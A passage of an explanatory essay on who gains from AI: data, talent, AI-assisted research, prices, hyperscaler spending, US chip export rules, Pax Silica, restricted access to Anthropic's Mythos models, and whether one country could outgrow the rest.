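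However, extra data helps less the more a company already has. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that ten times as much training text roughly halves the part of a language model's error that more text can remove. They measured ordinary text, and data from users may be more valuable because it shows what people want. But companies have not so far needed the most users to make a leading model, since Anthropic and DeepSeek both built excellent models while they had far fewer users than OpenAI.

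User data may matter more in specialized work. The public internet has few records of how insurers settle unusual claims, so a company whose software insurers already use could have a lasting advantage.

### Talent and money

Researchers move to places with good laboratories, and investors follow them. According to World Bank data, which exclude China, about 200 more leading AI researchers and inventors moved to the United States than left it each month between 2011 and 2024. India had a net loss of about 200 a month. It still had about 50,000 in 2025, the second most in the data after the United States, which had about 220,000.

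India therefore pays to educate many people whose work benefits American companies. Some return with experience and contacts, and others send money home, so emigration isn't a pure loss. But a start-up in Bangalore has to compete with companies in California for the best engineers, and high-income countries receive 91 percent of AI venture capital.

The wider AI workforce is less concentrated in California. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Australia gained the most AI workers relative to their size in 2025. Rich countries can evidently attract AI workers even if they don't train frontier models, but this does little to help the countries those workers leave.

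### AI that speeds up AI research

If better models help researchers build even better ones, a small lead could grow. This may be the most powerful of the mechanisms, but the evidence for it is mixed.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent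 of complex coding tasks for running models.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had less encouraging results. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

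These results are compatible because OpenAI measured tasks that people had already defined, while Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea. For now, AI seems to help researchers more with their plans without replacing the people who make those plans.

Help with only some of the work has a limited effect on the total. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast, research as a whole becomes

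1 / (1 − a + a/k)

times as fast. Making half of the work five times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.67. Even if that half took no time at all, the factor would be only 2. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest.

Competitors also get much of the benefit, because the leading laboratories sell their models. A Chinese or French developer can use an American model released last month to write code for its own model. The leader's advantage comes from the models it hasn't released yet, so that advantage would grow if laboratories kept their best models to themselves for longer.

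If AI could do all the work of research, owning chips would matter even more than it does now, and the incumbents' position would be much stronger. A small laboratory can still compete today by hiring a few people with better ideas. But if AI agents supplied the ideas as well as the labor, a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers and test far more of their ideas.

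### How fast prices fall

Optimists reply that a country doesn't need to own AI to benefit from it, because the price of any given ability falls so quickly. The price of output as good as the first ChatGPT's fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later, or about 17-fold a year. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that prices for several levels of ability had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even a ninefold annual fall is very fast, but nobody should expect such rates to continue indefinitely.

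These figures describe the cost of a fixed level of performance, but people who want the best results keep moving to newer models and giving them longer tasks. If the price of a token falls by 90 percent and a task uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. In late 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices and the heaviest users as much as $23,000, amounts that a laboratory in Nairobi could not afford.

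Falling prices help latecomers most where an older model is good enough. An AI tutor that already explains fractions well doesn't need to get much better, and it will be cheaper next year. But a software company in Lagos that competes with one in London may need the newest model, and would have to pay the same price for it while earning less from its customers.

### Competitors and newcomers

The top model in performance rankings has changed several times since early 2025, and users can switch between models fairly easily. This limits how much any one developer can charge, and open-weight models limit it further.

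Nvidia is more secure, but some of its largest customers now also compete with it. At the end of 2025, Google's own chips had almost as much computing power as 4 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's customers are also becoming more varied. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center sales in the latest quarter, or 56 percent. Nvidia's reported growth rates imply that their share was about 69 percent a year earlier. Many of the other buyers are smaller cloud companies, but some of these rent their chips to the hyperscalers, so ownership of the chips is spreading a little faster than control over them.

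OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are the best evidence that newcomers can still win. Both overtook much older companies in building language models. Google had researchers, chips and billions of users, and its employees had invented the design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI released the first chatbot that became a mass product. This resembles the replacement effect, since Google earned most of its money from search advertising and had reason to be careful with a product that might replace search.

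But both newcomers relied on incumbents to succeed. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Both laboratories own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Microsoft, Amazon and Google therefore profit from the newcomers both as investors and as suppliers of hardware.

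The five largest frontier AI laboratories used only about a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equal to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's median estimates. The rest went to cloud customers and to products such as advertising and search. The share used by OpenAI and Anthropic is growing, according to Epoch AI.

A newcomer with enough money can also build its own data centers. xAI started in 2023, and by June 2025 its Colossus supercomputer contained hardware worth more than $7 billion. xAI's owner, SpaceX, rents some computing to Anthropic and Google. This is real competition, but only people who can raise billions of dollars can take part.

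### Who has gained so far

Nvidia has gained more clearly than any other seller, with a net profit of $65.3 billion in a single quarter. Its biggest customers have gained less clearly. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year, and Google's cloud revenue in early 2026 was 63 percent higher than a year before, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. But all of the five companies in the spending table except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

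Negative free cash flow means that the companies are betting on future revenue. It does not necessarily mean that they are losing money, because the equipment will be useful for years. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (March 2026) reported that analysts could not yet trace appreciable returns to the spending on AI, though demand for computing exceeded supply.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the bet requires. If a company spends K on equipment that lasts T years and wants a yearly return of r, the equipment has to earn

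K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

a year after running costs. For $828 billion, six years and 10 percent, this comes to about $190 billion a year. That covers only the spending of 2026, and the companies plan to spend more in 2027. With about a billion people using AI, it amounts to $190 per person per year. (Some of the money goes to warehouses and rockets, so the true figure for AI is lower.) Most users pay nothing, so businesses will have to pay most of it.

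Model developers also paid much of their revenue to suppliers. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures imply that it spent about $17 billion on computing.

Users have probably gained more than any of these sellers. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson surveyed Americans in 2025 and found that users would want $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month. Across 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion a year. The main developers' American revenue from such products was about $7 billion in 2024. People answering a survey may misjudge what they would accept, but the estimate would have to be more than ten times too high for the sellers to have received most of the benefit.

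Older technologies followed the same pattern. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got nearly all the rest. If AI is similar, who owns the chips and models matters less than who uses them.

That is a strong argument against the pessimists, but latecomers gain less because the benefit to users goes to the places where people use AI, and use per person is still far higher in rich countries. The sellers' profits are even more concentrated, mostly in the United States, with smaller shares in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

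The split of benefits between users and suppliers could also change. Prices are low today partly because investors are willing to wait for profits, and users would keep less if only two or three suppliers remained.

### What the fall in AI shares shows

The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value on October 30, 2026, partly because investors worried about AI spending. Chip shares as a group lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Nvidia's shares closed at $155.46 on November 17, 36 percent below their 12-month high, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋辞职后首份财报* (2026). The resignation of Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, may explain part of that fall.

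The fall in share prices suggests that investors have become less sure that the owners of AI equipment will keep the gains. Nvidia traded at only about 14 times its annualized earnings from the latest quarter, which is low for a company whose revenue has just doubled. Investors seem to expect its growth to slow sharply or its margins to shrink. They may be wrong, and the company was still worth several trillion dollars.

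AI may still be as useful as people thought, despite the fall. If companies have built too many data centers, they will have to rent them out cheaply, which will save their customers money at their shareholders' expense. Something similar happened after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. The American company Tyco had spent more than $2 billion on an undersea cable network, and in 2004 it agreed to sell it for $130 million to VSNL, an Indian company in the Tata group. Cheap international connections then helped India's outsourcing industry grow.

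Latecomers may not get as good a bargain from AI, because an undersea cable can work for 25 years, while an AI chip may be out of date in five. Microsoft and Google would also be among the companies best able to buy cheap chips after a crash, because they have large profits from other businesses. A crash could even make the industry more concentrated if it bankrupted smaller cloud companies and made investors unwilling to finance new ones.

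## Control over access to AI and the power of states

Most of the companies that own the leading AI models and chips are American, so the US government can restrict who uses them abroad. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from its most advanced models. How much power such control brings depends on how technology makes states powerful, which political scientists have disputed since long before AI chatbots.

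### Two theories of technology and power

According to the older theory, power goes to the country that dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries. Until other countries can make the same products, it earns unusually high profits, which can pay for armies and loans to allies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the idea as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Someone applying this theory to AI would look at companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI.

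Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. He told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found that they contradicted the usual account of how technology makes countries powerful.

Wide use of a technology could matter more than a large gain in one new industry. In a hypothetical economy, if a new industry makes up 3 percent of output and doubles its productivity, the whole economy gains about 3 percent. A technology that raises productivity by only 10 percent, but in 60 percent of the economy, adds 6 percent.

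Ding considers the most important complement to be what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors. Mechanics' institutes provided some of this training through evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities provided it through computer science degrees in the computer age.

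### Testing the historical cases

| | Leader in new industries | Economic leader afterwards | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain, in cotton | Britain | Engineers spread machinery to many industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread widely |
| Late twentieth century | Japan, in consumer electronics | United States | Computers spread further, especially in services |

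Britain led both in new industries and in spreading machinery, so its case doesn't help decide between the theories. Germany's case is a better test, but it supports Ding less clearly than the table suggests. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that between 1870 and 1913 income per person grew by 1.8 percent a year in the United States, 1.6 percent in Germany and 1.0 percent in Britain. Germany grew almost as fast as the United States, but from a lower starting point. The American population also multiplied by 2.4, which contributed more to the growth of the economy than rising income per person did.

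The main objection to the Japanese case is also about population. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. One reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy, however well it used computers. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 percent of American income per person and 71 percent of American output.

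Those two figures must be measured differently. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85 percent of the income per person its economy would have been only about 42 percent as large. The 71 percent figure uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests. The objection also matters for China, which has four times as many people as the United States and already has the larger economy when both are measured at comparable prices.

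Drezner finds Ding's history persuasive but doubts that it helps governments. Governments may recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and the benefits can take decades, longer than most politicians plan ahead. Ding replies that researchers can identify such technologies early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patents mention them.

Ding also compares a wider group of countries to see how training in software engineering relates to the spread of computers. This comparison tests whether skills help a technology spread, but not whether its spread makes a country powerful. Germany and Japan are good evidence that dominating a new industry is not enough to put a country ahead, but weaker evidence that wide use of new technology put the United States ahead.

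### What the theories predict for AI

Ding applies his theory to the United States and China. The table extends both theories to Europe and smaller states.

| | If power follows leading industries | If power follows wide use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong, because its companies lead in chip design, cloud computing and models | Strong, if its many software engineers spread AI through ordinary businesses |
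| China | Held back by its shortage of advanced chips | Could overtake the United States without having the best models |
| Europe | Weak, except in chipmaking machines | Could gain by using foreign models widely |
| Smaller states | Strong only if they control something scarce, as Taiwan does | Could become richer, but are too small to become great powers |

Both theories currently favor the United States, so its lead doesn't show which is right. The country ranks 21st in AI use, but this isn't strong evidence against Ding's prediction, because the ranking counts individual users, while his theory concerns productivity across a large economy.

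The theories recommend different policies. If leading industries matter most, a government should keep its best technology from leaking abroad. Ding thinks American politicians worry too much about leaks and should train more engineers and keep admitting Chinese students. But restricting access to chips could matter under his theory too, since a country needs chips both to train models and to run AI throughout its economy.

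Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, point out that Ding pays little attention to dependence on foreign technology. A European country could spread AI through every office and factory, as Ding recommends, and still lose access if the supplier's government ordered a cutoff.

### How an AI service differs from a steam engine

Governments also tried to control access to technology in the age of steam. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and banned exports of much of its textile machinery until 1843. But the technology still spread abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and helped build a spinning mill there from memory.

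Suppliers also had some power over price. James Watt's firm charged many customers a third of what they saved on coal. But once a mine owner had an engine, neither Watt nor the British government could switch it off remotely.

A company that runs an AI model in its own data center can cut off a customer immediately, raise the price, or give one country's firms a better model than another's. It can also change how the model behaves, for instance by making it refuse certain requests or answer political questions differently, and the customer may not notice. Competition limits all of this, since customers who expect bad treatment will look for another supplier.

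Chips are closer to steam engines, because they keep working after the sale, but American rules can still restrict how foreign owners use them. Under a rule from November 2026, the owner of a data center may need an American license to begin serving Chinese companies on a large scale, even if the owner took no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

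### American rules on chips

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes it as an ambitious framework for managing the spread of AI through exports and security terms. According to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, the rule would have required licenses worldwide for certain advanced chips and introduced the first export controls on model weights. It did not cover weights already published.

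The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, while about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most others would have had a quota equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. This middle group included India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the EU's 27 members.

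A country could have trained a good model within that quota, which was about 24 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. But it could not have built a cloud industry to compete with the hyperscalers. Google's own chips alone had about 80 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as the quota allowed.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, so for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

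The November 2026 rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they can't buy at home. BIS (2026) says cloud computing had made it easier to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule requires a license when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. It also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes.

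The rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to unauthorized buyers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales to American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule therefore favors incumbents such as Microsoft, which can buy chips for a data center in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian cloud company needs.

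### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

The United States also offers access as a reward for cooperation. In December 2025 it started Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of chips and everything needed to make them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the UK signed the founding declaration, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), and India joined within a few months. Some observers see it as a "club" whose members could cut outsiders off from parts of the chip supply chain, though the US State Department has always presented it as more about AI than chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

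The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Its great asset is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power.

Signing may also affect how countries regulate AI. In the same month, nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica that favors policies for growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

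Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips. Singapore was a founding signatory, but less than a year later the United States introduced new license requirements for five countries, including Singapore.

China launched a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), in July 2026. It is open to almost any country and promises to help finance infrastructure, according to Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026). IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warns that the two groups could create separate digital worlds. That would make it harder for systems to work together, and switching would be costly for a country that had built on one side's technology. For now the division is incomplete. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, while Vietnam and Saudi Arabia had joined neither by late August.

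### Who could use Claude Mythos

A company can also restrict access on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws in software that a general release would be dangerous. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organizations so they could fix flaws before attackers found them (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus*).

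The UK was soon testing Anthropic's model, while European authorities knew little about it. The European Commission asked for access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model.

Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since attackers could have used the same model. But organizations outside the program had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in their software. The advantage of having access was probably temporary, because open-weight models were only months behind on hacking tasks.

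The US government then imposed much wider restrictions on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It ordered the company not to provide certain advanced models to foreign users without a license. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use and stopped expanding access to Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Some participants in the April program, including Cisco, kept Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had recently been invited to join, was excluded (The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

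European politicians had long worried that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI, and the order renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing power under their own control (Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026)). Anthropic has since returned to public releases, but the episode showed that foreign customers could lose a model within days of its launch through no fault of their own. It also gave them a reason to choose non-American suppliers, so the United States could weaken its control by using it too often.

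### What dependent states can do

A government can compare the cost of a backup with the loss it would prevent. Let p be the yearly chance of a cut-off, d its length in days, L the loss per day and s the share of the loss that a backup would prevent. The backup pays for itself if it costs less per year than

p × d × L × s.

If a tax office has a 5 percent chance each year of being cut off from AI for 60 days, and each day costs it $1 million, a backup that prevents 80 percent of the loss is worth up to $2.4 million a year. That might pay for a second supplier, but not for a national frontier model. A government may reasonably pay more than that, because a backup also makes it harder for another country to threaten the government.

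Different backups protect against different problems:

| | If the main model's developer stops service | If chip exports stop |
|---|---|---|
| One foreign model | Service ends | Service continues |
| Models from two countries | The user switches | Service continues |
| Open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Service continues | Service continues while the cloud company serves the country |
| Open-weight model on the country's own chips | Service continues | Service continues until the chips wear out |

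**National infrastructure.** The EU plans to spend €20 billion on up to five "gigafactories", large data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At $30,000 a chip, the chips for one center would cost $3 billion, and they may be out of date within five years. Critics point out that Europe would still buy most of the chips from Nvidia. If Ding's theory is right, the money might also do more good helping ordinary firms use AI.

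Having a data center on its soil does not give a state control over it. A manager at Microsoft France told the French Senate in 2025 that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

**Several suppliers.** When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, a customer that already had a contract with OpenAI could have switched. A second supplier is usually the cheapest protection, but the customer has to keep testing both models and avoid building its software around the peculiarities of one. Two American suppliers give little protection against an order that covers every American company, so one supplier should be from another country, such as Mistral in France.

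A country can keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, though the model will slowly become outdated if developers stop publishing new ones. The country also needs chips, and skilled staff to run the model and check it for security problems.

**Pooled computing.** Small countries can share a data center that none could keep busy alone. If five countries each need 400 chips on an average day and 1,000 on their busiest, separate centers would need 5,000 chips in total. A shared center might need only 3,000 if their busy days differ. European countries already share supercomputers through a joint program called EuroHPC. But countries that share a center must decide who goes first when they all need it at once, as they might during a cyberattack. The host country could also cut off the others.

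The Gulf states have bargained for access to AI with cheap energy and large sums to invest, both of which American AI companies want. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. The Emirates had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of Nvidia's best chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, up to 35,000 for each.

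The terms were partly political, since G42 had to give up Chinese equipment. The United States can also refuse the next license, so the Emirates have access but still depend on Washington for it. Few countries could make a similar offer. Some have minerals instead, including Chile, which joined Pax Silica, and Indonesia, which joined WAICO. But minerals give a country bargaining power only if buyers can't easily get them elsewhere.

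Most poor countries would do better to spend money on a contract with a second supplier and a tested open-weight backup than on a national model. A larger computing center makes sense once enough people are using AI to use its capacity.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The discussion so far has assumed that a leader's advantage stays limited. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a lead in AI could grow until one country produced nearly everything. His argument assumes AI that can do essentially all human work, including physical work through robots. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would in turn produce more, so growth would keep speeding up. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect this.

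With ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. In Davidson's model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has output

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years. Its growth rate is k × Y, so the larger economy always grows faster. This example starts with two separate economies of 60 and 40 and sets k at 0.001, so they initially grow by 6 and 4 percent a year.

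| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only a period of acceleration.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leading country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded with one another, they would grow faster than it did. To pull away, a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already produce. Davidson thinks the United States alone could reach about 70 percent, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. By Maddison's estimates, however, Britain's share only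 about tripled between 1700 and 1870, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the United States barely past half.

No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to reinvent ASML's machines. Davidson replies that a fast-growing country might accept a temporary loss in exchange for lasting dominance, or gradually separate from other countries.

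He takes copying more seriously as an objection. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. If each country's growth also depends on a share s of the other's output, the leader grows faster than the follower by

k × (1 − s) × (leader's output − follower's output).

With no copying, the leader in the example initially grows 2 percentage points faster. If s is 0.9, it initially grows only 0.2 points faster, and with perfect copying the difference disappears.

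Copying would be hard to prevent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new machines in Germany. A government that wanted to stop this would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely be a group of American allies extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

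Faster growth could weaken this objection. If two economies follow the same growth path three months apart, the leader is only 0.6 percent larger when output doubles every 30 years, but eight times as large when it doubles every month. At the faster rate, even a lag as short as that of today's Chinese AI developers would matter a great deal.

Some commenters on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* think a lead of several months could be enough, because the first company with superhuman AI would keep its best technology to itself and use the time to slow its competitors down. Davidson thinks this is possible but doesn't expect it, partly because building factories and running physical experiments takes time even with very clever AI.

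Economic size also may not bring political control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out in the same discussion that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepts that the essay overlooked this but suggests that a country so far ahead might eventually be able to disable its rivals' weapons. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so deterrence would protect them much less unless a nuclear ally defended them.
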